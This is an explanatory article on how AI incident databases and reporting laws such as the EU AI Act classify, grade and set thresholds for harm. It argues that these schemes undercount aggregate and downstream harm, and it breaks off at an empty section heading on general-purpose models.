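# How narrow harm categories in AI incident reports miss aggregate and downstream harm

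## What is an AI incident report, and how can damage drop out of it?

An AI incident report is a written record of an event in which an artificial intelligence system caused harm, helped to cause it, or came close to causing it. The practice comes from older industries. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examined nine in the United States that have established systems for reporting accidents, including aviation, nuclear power, pesticides and pharmaceuticals. The practice is newer in AI, and *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), still described "AI incident" as an "emerging term".

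Most schemes sort the harm in a record into a category, and many also grade its severity. This process can leave out damage, especially damage that is slight for each person or that affects people indirectly.

### Who writes the records, and why

Most of the records that outsiders can read are in public databases. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository. Anyone can submit an alleged incident to either, and editors filter the submissions. The OECD runs a monitor that crawls the web for media reports. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) wrote that the AI Incident Database held more than 750 incidents, backed by over 3,000 outside reports, and that its purpose was to make similar incidents less likely to recur. The AIAAIC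 Repository also serves teachers, journalists and campaigners. All three sources depend heavily on the press, which skews their contents. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) warn that news-based databases have too many acute, dramatic events reported in English and too few chronic, diffuse ones.

AI developers also publish their own disclosures, mainly system cards, which accompany new models and describe their capabilities, safety tests and known failures. Some developers also release figures on how people use their products. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Journalists could not have counted these people themselves. But companies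 largely choose what to disclose, and *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers have little incentive to admit harms when doing so exposes them to lawsuits and bad publicity.

Some laws also require companies to report incidents to a public authority. The European Union's AI Act makes providers of high-risk AI systems report serious incidents to national regulators, and California's SB 53 makes developers of the most advanced models report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither law requires the authorities to publish these reports, so the public may never see them.

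Wei and Heim distinguish between using a reporting system to learn from failures and using it to hold someone accountable for them. Few systems manage both, because people who fear a fine do not volunteer their mistakes. The public databases are meant for learning but often lack the technical detail needed for it. Companies that have this detail send it to a regulator when they are required to.

### What counts as an incident

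Broadly, an AI incident is an event or series of events in which an AI system contributes to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Organisations disagree about whether near misses count as incidents, and about what form an event must take to qualify.

The OECD definition is the most elastic about shape. It covers an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. The harm must fall into one of four groups:

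- injury or damage to health, including mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights or of legal protections for fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Near misses go into a separate class, "hazards".

The AI Incident Database collects any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. An allegation is enough. The database's current guide, Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), includes near misses only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, an event qualifies if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down.

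AIAAIC defines an incident differently, as "a sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and that causes or could cause harm (quoted in Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*).

| | Shape of the event | Must harm have happened? | Indirect harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Event, circumstance or series of events | Yes; near misses are hazards | Included by name |
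| AI Incident Database | Specific event or traceable episode | No; an allegation or near harm is enough | Included if the harm would probably not have happened without the AI |
| AIAAIC | Sudden event that becomes public | No; potential harm is enough | Not mentioned in the definition |

Suppose a companion chatbot leaves many of its users a little more isolated and dependent over a year. Under the OECD wording, this could be an incident because it is a circumstance that harms the health of a group. The AI Incident Database would normally call for a specific event. Atherton and McGregor direct editors to file a study that reports a pattern without individual cases as an "issue", a separate class for hazards and concerns, though they allow exceptions. The harm isn't sudden, so it fits AIAAIC's definition poorly, but that repository also lists "controversies" and might include it as one. These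 decisions about how to classify the case come before anyone grades the harm.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 child-related incidents from these three databases, concludes that dependency, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional problems are probably under-counted because they rarely produce a discrete event to report. This is an inference from how the databases work, and nobody has a count of the missing cases to check it against.

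If an incident meets the definition, a scheme may then assign it a severity, which is a grade for the harm in that one record, often on a scale of 1 to 5. Perset and Aranda foresaw trouble with grading records one at a time. They write that smaller incidents may accumulate into a serious one, and that the phrase "series of events" allows for this. They don't specify who should add up the incidents or how many it takes, and they leave each jurisdiction to define "serious".

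### Four kinds of harm

Suppose a bank's AI fraud filter wrongly blocks a customer's card at a supermarket till, and the customer goes home without food. This is direct harm, meaning harm that follows from the system's output or action with no other decision or event in between.

The blocked card also stops the rent from going out, so the landlord charges a late fee. The fee is a secondary harm, meaning one that follows from the direct harm or reaches people through later decisions and events.

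Enabling harm is harm that a person or another system causes and that the AI made possible, easier or larger. For example, a fraudster might use an AI tool to clone a young man's voice, then call his grandmother and persuade her to send money. The tool may have worked as its makers intended. Secondary and enabling harm together make up downstream harm.

Aggregate harm is the total of many harms that are each too small for anyone to record or grade as serious. If a company's support chatbot wastes ten minutes of each caller's time before a human picks up, hardly anyone will complain, but a million callers will lose about 167,000 hours. Aggregate harm is a matter of size, so it can be direct or secondary. The wasted time is direct harm, while a million late fees would be secondary.

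Abercrombie and colleagues found that separating primary, secondary and tertiary impacts is "trickier than first meets the eye". For example, when a chatbot gives wrong advice about a medicine and the user follows it, the harm is strictly secondary, because a human decision comes between the output and the injury. Many people would still blame the chatbot directly.

### Four points at which damage drops out

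Sometimes **no category fits the harm**. Gomez and colleagues built a procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tried it on ten cases, including a wave of non-consensual deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbot use. Measured against the quantified descriptions in the procedure's five-level scale, neither of these two cases reached level 4 in any category, because no description matched distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the scale had no way to combine the scores. The procedure's designers picked the ten cases themselves, so the results show how the problem can arise but not how common it is.

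Damage can also disappear when **the counting unit splits it** across records. The counting unit is what one record stands for, such as one event, one victim, one system, or a group of events with a shared cause. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues explain that editors could treat the scandal as one event or as a separate incident for each family. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for it. Separate records would have shown the harm to each family but not the overall scale that led the government to resign.

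Even within one database, the number of instances a record represents can vary enormously. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. For 2024 they found two records, representing two instances. For 2025 they found twelve, which they estimated represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Six of the twelve concerned individual people and three were safety tests, so nearly the whole total must come from the remaining three, each of which covers many cases. Counting these records is therefore a nearly useless way to count harms.

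In other cases, **the causal cut-off excludes the harm**. This cut-off is the point in a chain of events beyond which a scheme no longer attributes harm to the AI system. The AI Incident Database's editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The cloned-voice fraud counts under this test. The database also hosts a stricter harm taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which requires harm to be "directly linked" to a consequence of the system's behaviour, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*. The late rent fee might not meet that requirement. The looser test also has a weakness, because it depends on what would have happened without the system, which Paeth and colleagues say may be impossible to know.

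Finally, **a harm can fail to meet the reporting threshold**, the level or kind of harm at which a report becomes mandatory. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users. The breach would not meet California's threshold, which is death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage.

A harm can drop out at several of these points, so if one is fixed, it may still drop out at the next. If a scheme has no category for emotional dependence, nobody can grade it, and an ungraded harm cannot cross a threshold. Harm that no one notices or mentions never reaches the scheme, so better categories alone would not capture it.

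### An invented example

The following case and its grading scale are invented. A payment company's AI system has a fault that overcharges 400,000 customers by $50 each, and none of them gets the money back. In the same month, another company's AI system makes a bad trade that costs one client $2 million. The reporting scheme uses a separate record for each victim. It grades losses under $1,000 as negligible and losses of $1 million or more as serious, and only serious losses require a report to the regulator.

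| | Faulty payment system | Bad trade |
|---|---|---|
| People who lost money | 400,000 | 1 |
| Loss per person | 50 dollars | 2 million dollars |
| Total loss | 20 million dollars | 2 million dollars |
| Grade of each record | Negligible | Serious |
| Reports to the regulator | 0 | 1 |

The regulator receives a report of the trade but not of a loss ten times as large, because the scheme counts each 50-dollar loss separately and each is far below the threshold of 1 million dollars. If the scheme instead kept one record per faulty system, a single record would show the full 20 million dollars and easily exceed the existing threshold. Lowering the threshold to 50 dollars would send the regulator 400,000 reports, none of which would contain the total. Neither the harm category nor the causal cut-off excludes the loss, since the scheme recognises financial loss and the system took the money directly.

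An incident record should include the total loss even if the severity grade measures only how badly the worst-off victim fares. That way of grading severity is defensible, since losing 2 million dollars may ruin a person, while most people get over losing 50. But a regulator who never sees the 20 million dollar total cannot decide how much weight to give it.

Whether damage is reported also depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 1 billion dollars, neither the merged record nor the bad trade would be reported.

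## How do public incident databases classify and grade harm?

The AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and the AIAAIC Repository use much the same sources, mostly news, but differ in how they turn a story into an entry. Two other schemes, one from Georgetown University and one from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), classify and grade the harm in the AI Incident Database's entries.

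### From news story to entry

The AI Incident Database separates reports from incidents. A report is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing. An incident is the editors' short account of one event, with every report about that event attached. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. If a regulator later investigates the obstruction, editors add the regulator's notice to the existing incident. They do the same with lawsuits, corrected figures and newly discovered victims.

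Each event appears once, however many newspapers cover it, so the count of incidents stays the same when an event turns out to have hurt far more people than the first report suggested. Editors fill in a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. None of these fields holds the number of people harmed or a severity grade.

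Editors have some freedom in how they count a series of events. They can record a disinformation campaign as one incident and add separate incidents for episodes within it that have their own victims or consequences. Atherton and McGregor warn against creating one for every post, image or target. What counts as one incident therefore varies. The database has entries for single Tesla crashes, while another entry, which Paeth and colleagues cite, covers a federal investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents.

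The OECD monitor automates nearly all of this, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Event Registry, a news service, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models from OpenAI then sort the AI-related groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. Another model uses three articles from highly ranked outlets to write a summary and assign a harm type and a severity. To merge duplicates, software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model determines whether the new event belongs with any of them.

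The monitor can miss secondary harm because it grades incidents early. It gathers articles for four days after an event, and the model assigns the severity when the entry joins the monitor. If a faulty benefits system wrongly stopped payments and families fell into debt over the following year, the grade would reflect only the first few days of coverage. The OECD warns that later articles will probably become a separate event, so the debt could appear in the monitor with no connection to its cause.

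AIAAIC relies on people and draws on a wider range of documents. In 2024, Abercrombie and colleagues reported that it held more than 1,500 incidents and issues, based on an estimated 10,000 or more media, legal, research and other reports. The taxonomy they designed for it divides nine types of harm, including psychological, reputational and environmental harm, into 69 specific harms. Annotators can attach several harms to one incident and mark each as actual or potential. Some harms appear at two scales. For example, "personal health deterioration" is a physical harm, while "damage to public health" is a societal one. The societal label lets annotators record health damage that is slight for each person but widespread, though it does not show how many people are affected.

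### Issues and variants

The AI Incident Database originally had one class of report, the incident. Two years after its launch, its editors had a backlog of reports that did not fit. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, attribute this to an "eventy" definition of an incident. One report showed that small changes to street signs could fool machine learning systems, but nobody had exploited this weakness. The editors created a second class, the issue, for alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected".

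That definition combines harm that has not happened with harm that nobody has noticed. Under the current editing rules, studies that report a pattern without individual cases also count as issues. A hypothetical attack on a street sign can therefore get the same label as a measured disparity that affects thousands of people. A researcher who downloads only the incidents will miss both.

Editors can also record repeated harm as variants. A variant is a separate incident that involves the same AI system as a known incident, with similar causes and similar harm. McGregor and colleagues introduced variants because they expected generative AI to produce far more incidents than editors could write up. They also hoped that large collections of variants would become material for safety tests. Variants could capture aggregate harm well. If a chatbot gave the same bad advice to a thousand people, the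 database could hold one incident and 999 variants. But somebody has to document each case, and when the system behind either event is unknown, Atherton and McGregor usually prefer to link the two as related incidents.

Under their rules for service outages, editors also should not "use scale as a substitute for harm". If thousands of people cannot reach a chatbot for an afternoon, editors leave the outage out unless it had some serious effect, such as interrupting emergency care. The rule is sensible, since the database would otherwise fill up with outages. But the same reasoning would probably exclude a support chatbot that wastes ten minutes for each of a million callers, because Atherton and McGregor ask editors to separate harm from "ordinary friction", and each caller has suffered only friction.

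### Georgetown's test for AI harm

Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) annotated about 100 incidents from the database and built a general framework from the experience. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, set out four elements, all of which must be present:

1. an entity (a person, place or thing) that experienced
2. a harm event, or a "harm issue" in which harm could reasonably have occurred but did not,
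3. with a direct link to a consequence of the behaviour of
4. an AI system.

The self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 passes the test because the car's AI model had difficulty classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and so recognised this one too late. Hoffmann and Frase contrast it with a driverless metro train that hit a wall in Delhi in 2017. The train used AI, but the AI was not linked to the damage, which happened because staff failed to deploy the brakes after a maintenance check.

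For a "direct link", Hoffmann and Frase require a clear chain of events from the AI's behaviour to a harm that would not have occurred without that behaviour. The test is less strict than its name suggests, because the AI need not be faulty or the only cause. They count deepfake pornography as AI harm, although the tool works as intended and a human user chooses the victim. The test therefore covers harm that the AI only enables, and it might also cover the late rent fee that followed from a blocked bank card. Long chains are hard to prove in practice, because news articles seldom document them.

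Annotators next decide whether the harm is tangible or intangible. Tangible harm is material harm that a third party can observe and verify. It covers injury, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. Intangible harm includes biased treatment, harmful content and violations of privacy or civil rights. CSET separates the two because annotators agree much more readily about a broken arm than about distress. In one incident, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball. People would disagree about whether this was an inconvenience or emotional harm to the referee or the fans.

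CSET made a version of its harm framework with more detailed rules for the AI Incident Database. Tangible harm has no minimum size, so scraped skin counts, but it must affect specific and potentially identifiable victims, such as patients misdiagnosed by a hospital's faulty tool. For intangible harm, annotators need only be able to describe the affected group. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a Google system that showed advertisements for criminal record checks more often on searches for names associated with Black people. Diffuse discrimination can therefore qualify without a named victim, but a financial loss visible only in population statistics would be unlikely to qualify.

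The 2023 version of Hoffmann and Frase's framework records only three kinds of intangible harm: detrimental content, differential treatment, and damage to rights or democratic norms. They acknowledged that privacy violations and psychological harm were also relevant, but left them for possible later editions. They also postponed measures of severity and spread, which they said could together help show a harm's aggregate impact. Without these measures, the framework could be used to establish that harm had occurred, but not how much.

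Many entries in the AI Incident Database do not meet CSET's definition of AI harm. In the database's published figures, 7 of the 15 incidents that annotators placed in health and social work met the definition, as did 59 of the 82 in information and communication. The figures do not show which element of the definition the other incidents lacked, and it was not necessarily the causal link. Hoffmann and Frase describe a formula for estimating kidney function that included a multiplier for race and probably affected the care of tens of thousands of Black Americans. The formula was directly linked to harm, but CSET excluded it because a fixed formula is not an AI system.

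### Grades from a language model

The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds the severity grades that CSET had put off. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes the method. A language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, reads the reports on an incident, summarises them and lists the harms. In a separate request, the model grades the severity of each harm from the structured list alone, because commentary in the original articles had caused errors. The scale runs from 1, negligible, to 5, catastrophic, according to the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*. The ten types of harm are:

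- physical harm, and damage to infrastructure, property and the environment;
- financial loss;
- toxic or malicious content;
- differential treatment;
- harm to human or civil rights, democratic norms and privacy.

The list has no category for psychological harm. If a companion chatbot left its users isolated and dependent, the model would have to grade the damage under another category, such as physical harm or toxic content, or leave it out.

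Mylius spot-checked the grades and estimated that around 20% of incidents had a severity rating that differed from a human's by one or two points. Disagreement was more common in categories that depend on wording, such as civil rights, than in those with numbers to check. An error of two points can turn a negligible harm into a moderate one, so Mylius was right to call the patterns in the data "illustrative".

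The tracker's lowest rating, 1, seems to cover both slight harm and no harm of a given kind. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) prints a few sample rows from the tracker, including one for the Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people. That entry has a 4 for direct physical harm and a 1 for direct harm from malicious content, although malicious content played no part in the crashes. Aggregate harm consists of slight harms, and an analyst who wanted to add them up could not separate them from ratings that mean no harm.

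### Direct, indirect and inferred severity

These databases record more than direct harm. The tracker gives each of ten types of harm three severity ratings, making 30 ratings per incident. The direct rating covers harm that the reports associate directly with the incident, the indirect rating covers secondary harm, and the inferred rating covers any additional severity that the incident information implies. Giudici and colleagues analysed a June 2026 export of 1,498 incidents, which contained 44,940 ratings.

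The researchers first calculated a score that rises as more incidents receive high ratings. They ordered the incidents from lowest to highest rating and measured the area under the resulting curve. The score would be 0.25 if every incident were rated 1 and about 0.92 if every incident were rated 5.

| Type of harm | Direct | Indirect | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 0.298 | 0.359 |
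| Civil rights | 0.316 | 0.297 | 0.358 |
| Privacy | 0.311 | 0.285 | 0.351 |
| Financial loss | 0.306 | 0.276 | 0.368 |
| Differential treatment | 0.305 | 0.290 | 0.325 |
| Democratic norms | 0.274 | 0.276 | 0.300 |
| Physical harm | 0.273 | 0.261 | 0.277 |
| Property | 0.260 | 0.254 | 0.263 |
| Infrastructure | 0.251 | 0.250 | 0.252 |
| Environment | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Most ratings are very low. Even for direct financial harm, which has one of the higher scores, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and only 10 are rated 5. Indirect severity is lower than direct severity for eight of the ten harm types. Inferred severity is higher than direct severity for eight types and practically equal to it for malicious content and environmental harm.

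Giudici and colleagues also measured how unevenly incidents fall across the five severity levels, taking the direct, indirect and inferred ratings together. They used a Lorenz zonoid, which extends the Lorenz curve to several dimensions. A Lorenz curve shows how unequally something, usually income, is distributed. Environmental harm was the most concentrated type, ahead of infrastructure, property and physical harm. One of the study's two main indices would reach 0.462 if every incident sat at a single level on all three ratings, and environmental harm scores 0.461. Giudici and colleagues warn that high concentration does not mean high severity, and the ratings for environmental harm cluster at level 1.

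The indirect and inferred ratings also have weaker evidence behind them than the direct ones. News stories often appear before secondary harm develops, so a model that reads them can grade only the consequences that a journalist mentioned or that it infers. Mylius's spot-checks did not test the three kinds of rating separately. The low indirect scores could mean that secondary harm is usually mild or that reports seldom describe it, and the high inferred scores could mean that journalists understate harm or that the model overstates it. Only following up real cases could show which explanations are right. The tracker shows that a scheme can include downstream harm, but its ratings are poor evidence of how much there is.

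### What human coders found

Human coding of incidents provides firmer evidence. For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), two researchers coded 499 generative AI incidents they had selected by hand from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They left out the OECD monitor because it is automated and defines incidents more broadly. After training on a random tenth of the incidents, they coded the rest independently and discussed every disagreement until they agreed. For each incident, they recorded up to two harms, up to two groups of victims, and every contributing failure.

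Malicious use was the most common failure, with 198 incidents, against 56 for hallucination, where a model presents false information as fact. Most incidents harmed people or organisations that had not used the AI system. For example, fraudsters used deepfakes to impersonate executives and steal from their companies, and others made pornographic images of people without their knowledge. These are cases of enabling harm, and the databases contain many of them. This pattern may be specific to generative AI. Li and colleagues note that Velázquez and colleagues analysed 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI and found that most harmed the person using the system.

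The coding has its own limits. The coders assumed the worst case when a report did not make clear whether harm had occurred. When an incident involved more than two types of harm, they recorded only the two most severe, so the data omit the milder ones.

Li and colleagues write that harms without a single precipitating event, such as the loss of critical thinking, psychological addiction and isolation, "are unlikely to surface in these databases". They inferred this from the two databases' definitions of an incident and did not measure what was missing. They also chose not to treat individual incidents as signs of a more gradual harm. For example, a copyright violation might be one step in the devaluation of human artists, but they thought coding it that way was too speculative.

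Incident databases generally miss aggregate harm, but Li and colleagues found an exception. They had to add a new type of harm, "overburdening ecosystems", after several magazines reported a flood of poor AI-generated submissions. Each story did little harm, but together they overwhelmed the editors, who closed their online submission portals. This harm reached the databases because it all fell on a few editors, who could see the total and had a reason to complain. When a harm is spread thinly over a million people, nobody both sees the total and has a reason to complain.

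### Is there really no environmental damage?

According to the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Severity* page, only one incident has a direct environmental score above 1. Taken at face value, this would mean AI has done almost no environmental damage.

The grades may well be accurate for the incidents in the database, since a wrongful arrest or a false legal citation does negligible harm to the environment. It is unclear whether the database includes the events that do more environmental harm. Li and colleagues found so few environmental harms that they left them out of one of their charts, and they traced only three incidents to the resources that generative AI consumes. In the tracker, 24 of the 1,498 incidents fall under "socioeconomic and environmental harms", the smallest of its seven domains.

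The editing rules make this scarcity likely whatever the true level of damage. Abercrombie and colleagues list the strain that data centres place on local energy and water supplies among the harms of AI. That strain is ongoing and has many contributors, so it has no incident date and can't be traced to a single output. An editor could record a specific event, such as a spill at a data centre, but would probably file a study of rising water use as an issue rather than an incident.

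The near-empty column therefore mainly reflects what gets recorded, and it does not indicate whether the damage is small or large. Electricity and water meter readings would be better evidence.

### Harm that editors cannot pin down

Editors may be unable to say much about an aggregate harm even when they accept it as an incident. Paeth and colleagues discuss an entry about YouTube, whose recommendation system allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to users who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether this harmed any individual viewer, but it could considerably affect public debate. The editors' policy in 2024 was to include such cases, which Paeth and colleagues described as perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare. Under the 2026 rules on aggregate studies, editors might file a similar case as an issue.

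Harm can also be hard to date. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, nobody can say exactly when the discriminatory algorithm began to influence decisions. The end of the harm is just as unclear, because some families lost children to foster care and the consequences continued long after the accusations. An analyst counting harm per year has no good way to assign the case to particular years.

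Severity is often uncertain because nobody knows how many people the system harmed or exposed. Paeth and colleagues distinguish information that is unavailable to outsiders from information that no longer exists or never did. A company may hold logs that a journalist cannot see, or it may not have kept adequate logs. They conclude that mandatory reporting would reduce these gaps but not close them. Annotators also often cannot tell whether intangible harm definitely occurred or was only possible.

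### The effect of relying on news

All these classifications start from events that somebody chose to publish. Hoffmann and Frase found in March 2023 that English-language articles made up more than 99% of the reports in the AI Incident Database. They concluded that the database probably undercounts incidents worldwide and gives too much weight to newsworthy harm. The OECD monitor ranks news outlets within their own countries to correct for geography. This may reduce bias by language and place, but the monitor still cannot record a harm that no outlet covers.

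Li and colleagues also suspect that the press over-reports sensational or familiar subjects, such as deepfake impersonation, and under-reports problems in how companies collect data or build safeguards. Workers who use AI without permission have good reason to hide it, so the resulting mistakes may never become public. These biases may partly explain why malicious use leads Li and colleagues' own list, since a deepfake scam is more newsworthy than a chatbot's routine errors.

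The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage while others fluctuate or decline. A theme's share can fall because the harm has become rarer, because journalists have lost interest in it, or because another theme has grown faster. Persistent low-level harm is especially likely to lose coverage long before it ends, because it is no longer news.

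## What do reporting laws count as serious?

Legislators have to decide in advance which harms a company must report, whereas editors of public databases decide what to record after a story appears. A company can keep any harm below the legal threshold to itself. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have set very different thresholds.

### Where European law stands in December 2026

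The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the AI Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems. In practice, this also delayed the date when companies must start reporting serious incidents, which many guides still give as 2 August 2026. The main rules now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

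The Omnibus did not amend Article 73, which contains the reporting duty, or list it among the postponed provisions. The *Article 73* page on the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu accordingly dates the duty from August 2026. But *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, dates it from December 2027 and August 2028, like the other high-risk rules.

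The bank's reading fits the rest of the Act better. The Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and without them it is hard to say who must report. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the new dates. A company that sells hiring software in December 2026 therefore probably has no duty to report under Article 73.

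Some systems may stay outside the duty permanently. If a credit-scoring system goes on sale in November 2027 and its design never changes significantly, its provider would not have to report harm it causes in 2030. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model. Providers of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

The European Commission's guidance on Article 73 also appears to be unfinished, so its examples may change. The Commission published a draft in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. In late July 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* noted that the final version had not appeared, and Latvijas Banka's page, which postdates the Omnibus, still lists a draft.

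Not every country is ready to receive reports, either. The Future of Privacy Forum found that only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had formally notified the Commission of a single point of contact for the Act. Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain had sent notifications that still depended on a final national decision.

### The four outcomes in EU law

Under Article 3(49) of the Act, an incident or "malfunctioning" of an AI system is serious if it leads, "directly or indirectly", to one of four outcomes, which DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes in its commentary:

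- someone dies or suffers serious harm to their health;
- critical infrastructure suffers a serious and irreversible disruption;
- someone breaches EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- property or the environment suffers serious harm.

One death or one serious injury is enough to qualify. The Act itself sets no severity test for rights violations, so on a literal reading a single unlawful act of discrimination would also qualify. The test for infrastructure is much stricter because the disruption must be irreversible. If a faulty AI system blacked out a city and engineers restored the power the next day, the provider could argue that the incident did not qualify.

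Other harms fit the definition less easily. Money lost to a faulty system qualifies only if it counts as harm to property, and emotional dependence on a chatbot qualifies only if it amounts to serious harm to health. The definition does not specify whether health includes mental health.

The word "malfunctioning" makes it easier to count gradual harm, because a malfunction can last for months. According to the law firm Hunton, the Commission's draft guidance lists misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as examples of an incident or malfunction. A hiring system that slowly became less accurate could therefore qualify without the sudden event that AIAAIC's definition of an incident requires.

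But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems. A companion chatbot that isolates its users will often fall outside that class, even if the harm is serious.

### Indirect causes

The words "directly or indirectly" cover harm far down the chain of events. Standard Intelligence, which publishes a compliance guide to the Act, gives the example of a physician who relies on an AI system's wrong analysis of a patient's condition and makes a decision that harms the patient. The provider must report an indirect serious incident because the AI's output contributed to the harm, even though the physician made the final decision.

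This is secondary harm, and a database editor might hesitate over it. Under EU law, the provider cannot dismiss the incident merely because a person made the final decision.

Article 73 also requires providers to report once they have established either a causal link or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. Accepting reasonable likelihood matters for secondary harm, because a causal link is often impossible to prove in the first few weeks.

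Slight harm is not reportable, even with the wide cut-off. The late rent fee from a wrongly blocked bank card is clearly linked to the AI, but it is not serious harm to property. The case for a report would be much stronger if the customer lost their home, though the Act has no rule for how many intervening events are too many. DLA Piper reports broad industry criticism of the definition's vague and undefined terms, which make it difficult to build a reporting process.

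A software provider will not normally know that a patient in a customer's hospital became ill. The Act requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to inform the provider when they identify a serious incident. A deployer that sees only the AI's recommendation and not its consequences will not know there is an incident to report.

### Deadlines and widespread infringements

Article 73 sets three deadlines, all counted from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident:

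| Type of incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

These are outer limits, and the provider should report sooner if it establishes the link sooner. It may send an incomplete report first and fill in the details later.

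The Act's term "widespread infringement" sounds as if it covers aggregate harm. The Act defines it as a breach of EU law protecting individuals that harms, or is likely to harm, their collective interests across borders. A breach qualifies if it affects people in at least two member states other than the one where it began or where the company responsible is based. Breaches with common features also qualify if the same operator commits them in at least three member states at the same time.

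The test for a widespread infringement depends on how many countries are affected, not how many people. An unlawful scoring system that affected a few hundred applicants in each of three small countries could qualify, while one that affected two million people in Germany alone might not. Article 73 also uses the term only to shorten the reporting deadline, and does not provide a way to combine minor harms into a serious one.

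### No rule for adding harms together

Suppose a fault in an AI system that ranks emergency calls delays 30,000 ambulances by four minutes each, or 2,000 hours in total. Most of the patients only wait longer. Some probably die because of the delay, but nobody can tell which deaths it caused.

The system is high-risk, the fault is a malfunction, and it caused the delays directly. The provider still might not have to report the fault, because no identifiable person has died or suffered serious harm. If investigators linked one death to the fault, the provider would have to report it within ten days, but the definition would not require the provider to add up the other 29,999 delays.

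The Act arguably already allows some harms to be added together. It counts harm by incident or malfunction, and one malfunction can harm many people. In the invented case of the payment company that overcharged 400,000 customers by $50 each, a regulator could treat the fault as one malfunction and the $20 million total as serious harm to property, since the definition doesn't limit the harm to one owner. But the definition also doesn't require the provider to calculate the total, so a provider that wanted to avoid a report could treat each overcharge as a separate, trivial loss.

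Scale matters more clearly in cases about fundamental rights. Standard Intelligence's examples of serious incidents include a recruitment system that discriminates by ethnicity or gender "across a significant number of applicants" and a credit-scoring system that rejects everyone from certain neighbourhoods. In both, the pattern makes the case serious. This is the closest that European practice comes to recognising aggregate harm. But if companies wait for a pattern before they report discrimination, someone has to collect the individual cases and decide when there are enough, and the Act doesn't set a number or period.

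The provider is the obvious candidate to track harm across customers, because it supplies the same system to many of them and Article 72 requires it to monitor how the system performs after sale. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan. A good template could include totals as well as individual failures, but recording a total in a company's own monitoring file does not report it to a regulator. Some financial rules, by contrast, require companies to consider related events together.

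The Omnibus may make it easier to notice when the same system keeps failing, because one office will receive reports from all over Europe. With some exceptions, providers must send serious incident reports on high-risk systems to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority if their AI systems run on their own general-purpose models or are built into very large online platforms. The AI Office then passes the information to the relevant country. But it will still receive reports only of incidents that were each serious enough to report on their own.

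### Duties on the largest general-purpose models

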